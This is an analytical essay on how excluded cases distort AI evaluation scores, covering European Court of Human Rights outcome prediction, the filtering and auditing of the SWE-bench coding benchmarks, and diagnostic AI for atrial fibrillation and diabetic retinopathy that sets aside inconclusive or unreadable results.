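Medvedeva and others ran an experiment in 2021 on European Court of Human Rights cases. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.92 when it used the facts from final judgments. The score was 0.64 when it used the summaries that the Court publishes when it communicates a case, before any decision.

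This fall of 28 points reflects leaked information rather than filtering. The Court wrote the two texts at different times, and the later one contains traces of the outcome. Part of the fall may also be due to the early summary containing less detail. Both texts exist only for applications that the Court took up, so neither score covers the ones that a single judge rejected.

A forecast from early summaries uses only information available before the judgment, but its score still applies only to cases the Court has communicated. A similar problem can arise with appeals. Researchers can avoid leakage by predicting a higher court's ruling from the lower court's decision, but Medvedeva and McBride point out that not every case that could go to appeal does. The test then covers only disputes that somebody thought worth continuing.

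### Outcomes that a decision hides

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem, using the example of defendants whom a judge keeps in jail until trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved.

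Such records can test an AI system only on applicants whom an officer approved. If the system would have refused one of them, the repayment record shows whether the system or the officer was right. If the system would have approved someone the officer refused, there is no loan to check. Suppose the system would approve 55 applicants, and officers had approved 45 of them. If 40 of those 45 repaid, the repayment rate among all 55 could be anywhere from 73% to 91%, depending on how many of the other ten would have repaid.

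Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this, called contraction, which works when some decision-makers are more lenient than others and receive similar cases. The evaluator starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and so doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. The evaluator then removes the people the model rates as riskiest, as if they had been detained, until the share of the lenient judge's defendants still free matches a stricter judge's release rate. If those still free miss their court dates at a lower rate than the people the stricter judge released, the model has done better at the same level of strictness.

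A randomised trial can reveal more. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and others for trials in which some officials decide with AI advice and some without. Such a trial can show exactly how the quality of decisions differs between the two groups, even though many outcomes stay hidden. For an AI system acting alone, it can give only upper and lower limits on the quality of the decisions.

How far the selective labels problem applies in Strasbourg depends on the question. If an applicant asks whether they will win, a rejected application has a known outcome, a loss, but outside researchers don't have its text. If the question is whether the state violated the applicant's rights, the outcome is also missing, because the Court never examined the matter.

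The bounds from the previous section are nearly useless for the second question. If a model is right on 79% of the applications that reached a judgment in 2025, its accuracy over all decided applications could be anywhere from 14% to 96%.

Reweighting doesn't help much either. It worked for the mole clinic because the cleared patients who had a biopsy could stand in for those who did not. Courts never rule on the merits of a late application, so no one can stand in for the applicants who missed the deadline. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues more generally that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail on selective labels, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. Contraction would also be hard to use, because an outside evaluator would need to know which judge decided each application and what the rejected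 ones contained.

### Abstaining on cases that were already admitted

A model might be able to handle unfamiliar applications by declining to judge them. In 2024, Santosh and colleagues tested abstention on the LexGLUE cases, combining five language models with four training methods and four ways of measuring confidence. For each article of the Convention, a model could either predict whether the article applied or abstain.

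The best measures of confidence came from running the model several times with different parts switched off and combining the results. All three beat the simpler method of taking the model's highest output score. Geifman and El-Yaniv had found the reverse on photographs, so an evaluator can't assume that a method that works on one kind of data will work on another. Penalizing the model during training for being more confident about wrong answers than right ones also helped, without reducing accuracy.

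Among the smaller models with legal training, those with a larger share of Strasbourg court documents in their original training text were worse at detecting their own errors. Santosh and colleagues suspect that these models picked up accidental patterns in the documents early on, and that later training did not remove those patterns.

These models abstain only on cases that have already passed the Court's own filter. If a model answered in 80% of those cases, and applications reached judgment at the 2025 rate, its answers would cover about 15% of decided applications. There is also little reason to expect the model to abstain on an inadmissible application, because its training data included none and it has no category for them. If the facts describe a serious beating but the applicant missed the deadline, the model may well answer "violation" with high confidence.

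### Who can use a merits-only score

A merits-only test is right for some users. A lawyer whose case the Court has already admitted wants to know how similar cases ended, perhaps to decide whether to accept a settlement. Including rejected applications would distort the answer. Medvedeva and McBride argue that developers should test a system on the data its particular users will have when they use it, and by that standard a test for this lawyer should exclude inadmissible cases.

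Few lawyers may be in that position, however. Aletras and colleagues note that a Committee can declare an application admissible and rule on its merits together, and Committees gave 622 of the 914 judgments in 2025. In such a case the lawyer learns that the Court has admitted the application only when the result arrives. For people at earlier stages, the 2025 figures give much lower coverage:

| Who is asking | Eligible applications | Share that reached a judgment |
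|---|---|---|
| Someone deciding whether to apply | about 46,900 | 15% |
| An applicant whose file is complete | 38,573 | 18% |
| An applicant whose case has got past the single judge | 11,085 | 63% |
| A lawyer who is certain of a judgment | 7,011 | 100% |

The first row adds the files that staff closed as incomplete or late, and the third leaves out everything that a single judge decided. Even in the third row, about a quarter of applications ended in rejection or removal from the list, and another 11% ended in a settlement or a government declaration. Applicants in that 11% may be satisfied, although no judgment records a violation. The choice of fallback rule determines whether they count as successes, and the right choice may differ between an applicant who wants compensation and one who wants a public ruling.

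Aletras and colleagues suggested that a model might help the Court find the applications most likely to involve a violation and deal with those first. Such a model would have to process every incoming application, including the large majority that a single judge now rejects. An accuracy of 79% on a balanced set of 584 judgments is very weak evidence that it could pick out the likely violations among all those applications.

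A better test for that purpose would label inadmissible applications separately from those that failed on the merits, as Santosh and colleagues recommend, so that a model can predict admissibility first and a violation second. The Court has the texts needed for such a test. A law firm could run a smaller version on its own files, which include the applications it lost at the first stage, as long as it used the documents as they were on the day it sent them.

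## Coding tasks kept because they run and can be scored

In the Strasbourg research, a court determined which cases had a ruling to predict. Developers of coding benchmarks choose their own cases, but they can only use problems that software can run and score. The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. AI companies have often quoted scores on it or a subset of it when releasing new models.

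### How a bug report becomes a test case

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. A careful fix comes with tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this history into a benchmark. The model gets the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix. It must write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The scoring software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything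 else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

A patch that the software can't apply counts as a failure. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, produced a usable patch for 43% of tasks and solved about 2% of all tasks. Scoring only the usable patches would have more than doubled its score, to 4.6%.

The model's failures therefore stay in the score, and the cases that go missing do so earlier, while the benchmark is under construction:

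| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from 12 popular Python projects | 93,139 | 100% |
| Merged, linked to an issue and changing a test file | 11,407 | 12% |
| Installs, runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 2.5% |

The share of real issues that could become a task is unknown. The 2.5% doesn't measure it, because some pull requests have no linked issue and the table omits issues that nobody fixed.

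This way of scoring requires the test requirement, because if every test already passed on the broken code, a model that changed nothing would get full marks. Training examples don't need to be scored, so Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement when they collected them, and gathered 19,000 from 37 other projects.

The filters also changed the mix of projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the tasks. Matplotlib, which draws charts, also supplied 18% of the pull requests but only 8% of the tasks. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 Django tasks, or 46%, in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that most companies came to use.

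Newer methods automate task construction but still lose many issues. *SWE-Factory* (2025) started with 671 issues in four programming languages and got valid tasks from 269 of them, or 40%. Some of the loss probably reflects the limits of GPT-4.1-mini, which set up the tasks, rather than problems with the issues themselves.

### The 2024 filter

Many of the original 2,294 tasks were unfair. In one, a user reports that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". A model might reasonably make the setting work, but the maintainers had decided to withdraw it. The test passes only if the program gives their exact warning about the withdrawal, whose wording the model never sees.

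OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a correct solution. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

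OpenAI was right to drop the tasks with unfair tests. A vague description is a weaker reason to drop a task, because users write vague bug reports all the time and programmers deal with them by asking questions. An evaluation of how a model copes with issues as users write them should count vague ones as eligible. The percentages imply, though, that at least four-fifths of the vaguely described tasks also had unfair tests.

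The filter doubled the score of the best open-source system, Agentless, a *scaffold* (software that gives a model its instructions and tools) running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the Verified subset.

Part of that rise could have come from easier tasks. The developers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Of the 500 tasks in the subset, they put 196 at under 15 minutes and 45, or 9%, at over an hour. In the original benchmark, about 22% of tasks were estimated to take over an hour. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the screening, the filter removed about 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the shorter ones.

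OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty to separate the two explanations. Scores within the bands rose after filtering, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. That fits the removal of impossible tasks, since a shift towards easy tasks alone would have left scores within each band the same. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 simpler tasks, scores within each band stayed about the same. In August 2024 the top score was 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark, so choosing easy tasks had raised it about as much as choosing fair ones did.

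A rough calculation also suggests that the loss of long tasks explains little of the rise. If GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take over an hour, its overall score of 16% would mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones, and the new mix would raise its total only to 18.7%. This ignores any shift towards quicker tasks among those that take less than an hour, but it leaves much of the rise to 33.2% to be explained by the removal of unfair tasks.

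Some of the excluded tasks were solvable, though. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that passed the screening, and those made up 31.7% of the original set, it must have solved about 8% of the others to reach 16% overall. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably "overzealous", because a single developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

### Tasks that would not run

Even a fair task can't produce a score if the evaluator's computers can't run it. Some tests need an internet connection, and others need versions of supporting software that no longer work together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but notes that this omits 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on the company's infrastructure. The practice was common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from a research group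 that runs its own tests, explains that Epoch uses 484 tasks and that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

GPT-5's 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357 tasks. Its score over all 500 would be between 71.4%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.0%, if it solved them all. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, published the same week, reports 74.5% on the full 500, which is inside that range. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead. It might well have done so, since that is a slightly lower success rate than it had on the other 477. But its reported lead is equivalent to two tasks in 500, which is too small to show that either model is better.

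The missing tasks are a skewed sample. Seven of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks come from Matplotlib, which has only 34 tasks in the subset, and two come from Django, which has 231.

The effect on scores may still be tiny. The SWE-bench team had run GPT-5 Mini on all 500 tasks, so Epoch AI could recalculate the model's score without the 16 tasks it had excluded. The score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that GPT-5 Mini had solved about ten of the 16. In the worst case, removing the 16 would add 3.2 points to the score of a model that solved every other task and none of these. That case is unrealistic because systems had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

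Epoch's check covers only one model and one list of exclusions, and it doesn't show what GPT-5 would have scored. But OpenAI published the names of the 23 tasks it excluded, so anyone with a working setup can run them. Anthropic later repaired its setup and used all 500 tasks.

### An audit of the failures

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, even though the tasks had been screened in 2024.

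The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that depends on details of the human fix. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", which the human programmer created and which doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. One pull request for the algebra program SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

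The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests can be passed. If none of them is flawed, the rate for all 500 tasks is about 16%. This minimum is already higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The maximum is unknown because some of the 362 may have tests so lenient that wrong patches pass, and a review of failures wouldn't find those.

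Deleting the 82 flawed tasks would be justified, but it would have the same one-sided effect as the physics review described earlier. If a model had solved 375 of the 500 tasks and none of the 82, its score would rise from 75% to 90%. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because it also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning used Django's release notes to work out a detail the issue did not require.

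Scores still kept rising, and by May 2026 LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a third-party leaderboard, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed the missing details or remembered them, or whether the reviewers were too harsh.

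OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

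This second audit also looked for lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of all tasks are both broken and passed. Removing the broken tasks could therefore lower or raise a model's score.

OpenAI no longer supports the two benchmarks that companies relied on most. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old pull requests. That should produce fairer tests, but the tasks will no longer be a sample of problems that programmers actually had.

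### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test, because they also want readable code, proper documentation and respect for the project's conventions. These qualities are difficult to check automatically.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on a small scale. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four. Maintainers had originally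 taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue across all 18.

Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate, but METR also raises a broader concern that the issues it chose, which have many tests, may be more clearly defined than most. Developers also increasingly train models on tasks that software can score, so models may be better at those tasks than at others. If so, a benchmark limited to scorable issues would overstate performance on issues in general. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require people to judge patches for issues that have no tests.

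In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from an AI and which from a person. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections must reflect taste or changing standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

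After that adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style, which no test in the benchmark measures. Others did not properly fix the issue or broke other code. Better tests might have caught those problems, so only the style rejections show a limit of automatic scoring itself.

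The comparison was not entirely fair to the models, because they had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

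The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were flawed, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. A patch can also be wrong for other reasons even when the task has an unfair test.

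Research on older repair tools found gaps of a similar size. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites results for three tools tested on a standard collection of bugs, where 51.5% to 62.5% of the patches that passed the tests were correct. Its own experiment used 52 passing patches for five bugs found by Google's error-detection tools. The human raters did not always agree, and the scoring guide they used was a major reason, so an expert's verdict also depends partly on the instructions.

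Some benchmark makers now score patches using both tests and maintainers' criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that grades each patch with hidden tests and a checklist, written by maintainers, that covers correct behaviour, style and project conventions. The score therefore reflects more of a maintainer's judgment, but every task still needs working tests and a maintainer willing to write a checklist.

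A maintainer's approval does not prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged patches that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Of 30 such patches, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code. Those patches have no fail-to-pass test, so SWE-bench's rules would exclude them, whether or not they made the program faster.

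## Medical images and recordings without a usable result

Many studies of diagnostic AI calculate accuracy without the patients whose photographs were too blurred to read, much as benchmark makers can delete a coding task that won't run. A clinic still has to decide whether to repeat the test, refer those patients to a specialist or send them home.

Much of the evidence comes from screening for two conditions. *Diabetic retinopathy* is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness if not treated in time, so clinics regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. *Atrial fibrillation* is an irregular heart rhythm that increases the risk of stroke. Some smartwatches can check for it using a short electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

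Two filters can exclude patients. The first is a quality check that rejects the photograph or recording before the system attempts a diagnosis. The retinal screening system IDx-DR, for example, has a separate algorithm that checks focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and shows the operator within seconds whether the photographs are good enough. The second filter applies later, when a system accepts and analyses the input but returns "inconclusive".

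Shinkins and colleagues similarly distinguish invalid from valid inconclusive results. An invalid result comes from a test that went wrong, such as one on a contaminated urine sample, and repeating the test may well fix it. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but fell between positive and negative, so a repeat should usually give the same result. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. A watch that returns "unclassified" may have had poor contact with the skin, or it may have clearly recorded a rhythm that its software can't classify.

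### The 3×2 table

The usual results table for a diagnostic test has four cells, because each patient either has the disease or doesn't, and each result is either positive or negative. A *3×2 table* adds a row for patients without a result. One evaluation of the Apple Watch produced these numbers:

| Result from the watch | Atrial fibrillation | No atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 129 | 7 |
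| No atrial fibrillation | 17 | 437 |
| Unclassified | 41 | 95 |
| Total | 187 | 539 |

If unclassified results are excluded, the watch's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation is 88% (129 of 146) and its specificity is 98% (437 of 444). If they are included, the watch correctly identified 69% of the people with atrial fibrillation (129 of 187) and 81% of those without it (437 of 539). Overall accuracy falls from 96% to 78%.

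The lower figures follow the *intention-to-diagnose* principle, which keeps everyone the test was meant to diagnose in the calculation. Under the rule given in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), a patient without a clear result always counts as an error, either a false negative if they have the disease or a false positive if they don't.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and no clinic could produce exactly these results by treating all unclassified recordings alike. If everyone with an unclassified recording went to a doctor, 170 of the 187 people with atrial fibrillation (91%) would be seen, along with 102 people who don't have it. If everyone ignored unclassified recordings, sensitivity would be 69%, but specificity would be 99%. The intention-to-diagnose figures combine the lower specificity of the first policy with the lower sensitivity of the second. They are still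 useful because they show how often the watch itself gave a correct answer.

The third row can also show whether a non-result is informative. The watch failed to classify 22% of the people with atrial fibrillation and 18% of those without it. In the whole group, 26% had the condition, compared with 30% of those with an unclassified recording, so an unclassified result barely changes the odds. But only 4% of the people whom the watch cleared had atrial fibrillation. Wearers with an unclassified recording are therefore about eight times as likely to have the condition as those the watch has cleared, and would be wrong to take "unclassified" to mean "probably fine".

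Researchers disagree about which non-results belong in the table. The 1987 proposal for a six-cell table put them all in one row. Shinkins and colleagues would include only valid inconclusive results and list the invalid ones separately, with their causes. Separate listing makes it easier to see which losses a better operator could prevent, but also easier to overlook the invalid results, since most readers will look first at the table and the percentages calculated from it.

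### Unclassified recordings from people with the disease

In the Apple Watch evaluation, most unclassified recordings came from people without atrial fibrillation, mainly because most of the group didn't have it. In contrast, most unclassified recordings in a study of a Withings smartwatch came from patients who had the condition. One possible reason is that atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast, and a watch may not classify a recording with a very high heart rate.

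This pattern is especially bad for sensitivity. Suppose a watch tests 100 people with atrial fibrillation and 100 without. It classifies 60 of the first group and gets 57 right, and it classifies 95 of the second group and gets 93 right. Its conditional sensitivity of 95% and conditional specificity of 98% look about equally good. But it detects only 57% of the people with the condition, while clearing 93% of those without it. The overall rate of non-results, about 22%, would not reveal that imbalance.

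Across studies, the pooled rate of inconclusive smartwatch recordings is about 15%. Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have headline figures near 95%. If a sensitivity of 95% was calculated after excluding 15% of the people with atrial fibrillation, the watches detected about 81% of all the people with the condition. If 22% were excluded, as in the Apple Watch evaluation, the watches detected 74%. A meta-analysis can make this correction only if the original studies reported inconclusive recordings separately for people with and without the condition.

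The wearer can also make another recording, which is the best practical argument for leaving the first failure out. If a second attempt classified half of the unclassified recordings in the Apple Watch table, and the watch was as accurate on those as on the rest, its end-to-end sensitivity would rise from 69% to 79% and its specificity from 81% to 90%. Both would still be well below the 88% and 98% in the table. Some second recordings would fail for the same reason as the first, for instance because the wearer's hands shake or their heart is still beating too fast.

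### Poor photographs that the software accepted

Quality checks in retinal screening can fail to reject bad input. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze at ten general practices in northern Denmark. Practice staff photographed the eyes of patients with type 2 diabetes, and the software looked for red spots on the retina. An eye clinic then re-examined 183 of the patients, and its specialists provided the reference diagnosis.

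RetinaLyze can return a grey result, which means that the image is too poor to analyse. It never did so in this study. But when two people with long experience of retinal images checked the photographs, they judged nearly a fifth of them ungradable. The accuracy analysis included 62 of these among its 336 images. Krogh and colleagues calculated the results with and without them:

| | All 336 images | Without the 62 poor ones |
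|---|---|---|
| Diseased images detected | 14 of 19 | 12 of 15 |
| Sensitivity | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 31.1% | 29.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.3% | 98.7% |

The rise in sensitivity is weak evidence because it depends on only four diseased images, two that the software detected and two that it missed. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 51% to 88% with all images and 52% to 96% without the poor ones. Detecting one more of the 19 diseased images would have raised the sensitivity for all images by five points.

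Of the 58 poor images without disease, RetinaLyze classified 56 as healthy, a higher rate than on the good images without disease. Excluding the poor images therefore slightly lowered specificity. The software flagged 15% of the good images but only 6% of the poor ones, although about the same share of each showed disease. A likely explanation is that blur hides red spots, and the software treats a photograph without visible spots as healthy. If so, blur partly accounts for the high specificity on poor images and would also make the software miss disease.

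Krogh and colleagues meant the second analysis to simulate a future service that filters out bad images. But filtering would not diagnose the patients, and 20 of the 183 had no usable image left. If a better quality check had rejected the same 62 images and the practice had referred all of those eyes to a specialist, 16 of the 19 images of diseased eyes would have led to a referral, compared with the 14 that the software flagged. False alarms would have risen from 31 to 87. Retaking the photographs would probably be better for most patients, but that only happens if someone notices the problem while the patient is still there.

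Staff at these practices often didn't notice poor images. Their training had taught them to check for themselves, but it had also told them that the software would detect poor images, and a few relied on the software. The camera showed each photograph at full size for only two seconds, and Krogh and colleagues suspect that some staff never reopened it for a closer look.

The problem is not unique to RetinaLyze, which is an older kind of system, though newer ones may judge image quality better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a test at an Indian community health centre, where human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The AI flagged only four of them as ungradable. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, affected 21 of the 50 eyes, so patients with a second eye disease were among those most likely to get an unreliable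 result.

A quality check can also be too strict. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), the AI rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 596. The human graders could therefore read at least 351 of the photographs the AI rejected. Since both errors occur, an evaluator can't assume that a system rejects the same images an expert would, and accuracy on "gradable" images depends on who or what judged them gradable.

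The Danish study also applied a less obvious filter, excluding images on which the two ophthalmologists who supplied the reference diagnosis disagreed about whether there was any retinopathy. They agreed on 94.8% of images, so few were lost, but the excluded images were probably difficult. Krogh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the software look better than it is. Neither column of the table corrects for this exclusion, even though the first includes "all" images.

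### Worst-case results in two American trials

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no doctor has to interpret the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision, which took place at ten primary care sites. The system was meant to detect retinopathy that was more than mild, the stage at which a patient should see a specialist.

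The trial enrolled 900 people, of whom 892 completed all the procedures and 819 entered the accuracy analysis. Among those 819, the system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The trial's headline sensitivity, 87.2%, comes from a statistical model.

Of the 73 people who completed the trial but were excluded from the analysis, 40 had no complete reference grading, so the AI's accuracy could not be checked for them. The other 33 had a reference grading but no AI result, because the AI had rejected their images as insufficient. Ten of those 33 had the disease. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83.2% (173 of 208). If the clinic refers everyone without a result, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity is 86.3%. Sensitivity therefore varies by nearly five points depending on how these ten people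 are handled.

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case only for the 40 people without a reference grading. Assuming that the AI was wrong about all of them gave a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. The sensitivity is below the trial's goal of 85%, although they write that the result would still have ruled out the inferiority hypotheses they had set in advance. If the ten diseased patients without an AI result were also counted as missed, sensitivity would fall to about 77%. That figure is very pessimistic, because the AI was surely right about some of the 40, but unlike the published worst case, it is a true lower limit for everyone who completed the trial.

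Of the 73 people who dropped out, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the 819 who stayed. This difference makes sense because a cloudy lens blurs the photograph. It also makes the accuracy figures less informative about patients with cataracts, who tend to be older.

A later trial tested a rival system, EyeArt. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0% for more than mild disease, using photographs taken without drops to widen the pupil. EyeArt could grade only 87.4% of the eyes that had a reference grade. If diseased eyes were as likely to be gradable as others, it detected about 83% of all diseased eyes, including those it could not grade. After staff dilated the pupils of the ungradable eyes and tried again, EyeArt could grade 97.4%, with similar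 accuracy, and the same calculation gives 93%.

The trial also planned a worst-case analysis, whose results are not in the abstract. However, a summary that the manufacturer prepared for the FDA in 2020, and that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, has detailed tables for 655 of the participants. It gives each eye one of three results and reports a second version of sensitivity that counts diseased but ungradable eyes as missed. The trial recruited some patients in the order they came and, for part of the time, let sites favour patients at higher risk of retinopathy. The results by group were:

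| Group | Sensitivity without ungradable eyes | Sensitivity with ungradable eyes counted as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, in order | 11 of 11 (100%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Eye clinics, in order | 37 of 39 (95%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Primary care, higher-risk patients allowed | 92 of 99 (93%) | 92 of 104 (88%) |
| Eye clinics, higher-risk patients allowed | 28 of 29 (97%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
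| All four groups | 168 of 178 (94%) | 168 of 188 (89%) |

The last group shows that high coverage can hide the loss of diseased eyes. EyeArt graded 96.5% of the eyes in this group that had a reference grade, but four of the six ungradable eyes had the disease, so sensitivity falls by 12 points when they count as missed. Across all four groups, 5.3% of diseased eyes were ungradable, compared with 2.3% of the others. The size of that difference is uncertain because the numbers are small and many of the eyes come in pairs from the same person, but it goes in the same direction as the difference in the IDx-DR trial.

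### Counting unreadable photographs as positive

Screening services usually have a rule for unreadable photographs. In England, patients with such photographs go for an eye examination with a slit lamp, a type of microscope. An evaluation can follow the same rule by treating an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral.

Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, kept every image from 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in three English programmes, including partial images and photographs that showed only a cataract. If the algorithm, EyeArt, couldn't assess an episode, the researchers counted its result as positive, because a human grader would then have to look at it. If the human graders couldn't assess an episode, the researchers counted the patient as needing referral.

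Counting failures as positive can make the software look more accurate than it is, because it gets credit for referring patients whose disease it didn't detect. EyeArt's sensitivity was 100% for the two most serious grades of retinopathy, which means that all 462 patients' images would have reached a human grader. But that figure includes any episodes the software failed to assess, so it doesn't show how often the software recognised the disease.

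Overall, though, including the 739 episodes that humans found ungradable lowered EyeArt's sensitivity from 98.8% to 95.7%. EyeArt had returned a negative result for 78 of them, so an analysis restricted to gradable images would have left out most of its 95 misses. A service that relied on the software alone would have told these patients to come back in a year, when the national rules call for a closer examination now.

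The English rule lowers specificity. EyeArt cleared 54% of the episodes that did not need referral, and about half of all episodes would still have gone to a human grader. Heydon and colleagues judged that acceptable because they were testing the software for sorting patients before human grading. In a clinic with no graders, the same result would mean very many unnecessary referrals.

*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (2019), a large American evaluation, started with 107,001 consecutive patient visits. It counted as referrals the 910 visits that EyeArt could not screen, but it excluded 5,291 visits (4.9%) that had no reference grade because the images were inadequate. Heydon and colleagues kept such cases in their evaluation in England, where they accounted for most of EyeArt's misses. If EyeArt also cleared some of the American patients with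 unreadable images, its score omits those errors.

Some new studies still exclude poor images altogether. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, sorted photographs by quality into three grades and used only the best grade to calculate accuracy. The middle grade includes mildly blurred photographs in which the macula, the centre of the retina, is not clear enough. Excluding these is reasonable when testing whether the AI can diagnose from a good photograph. It is harder to reconcile with the words "real-world" in the title, because mild blur is normal in photographs taken in an ordinary clinic.

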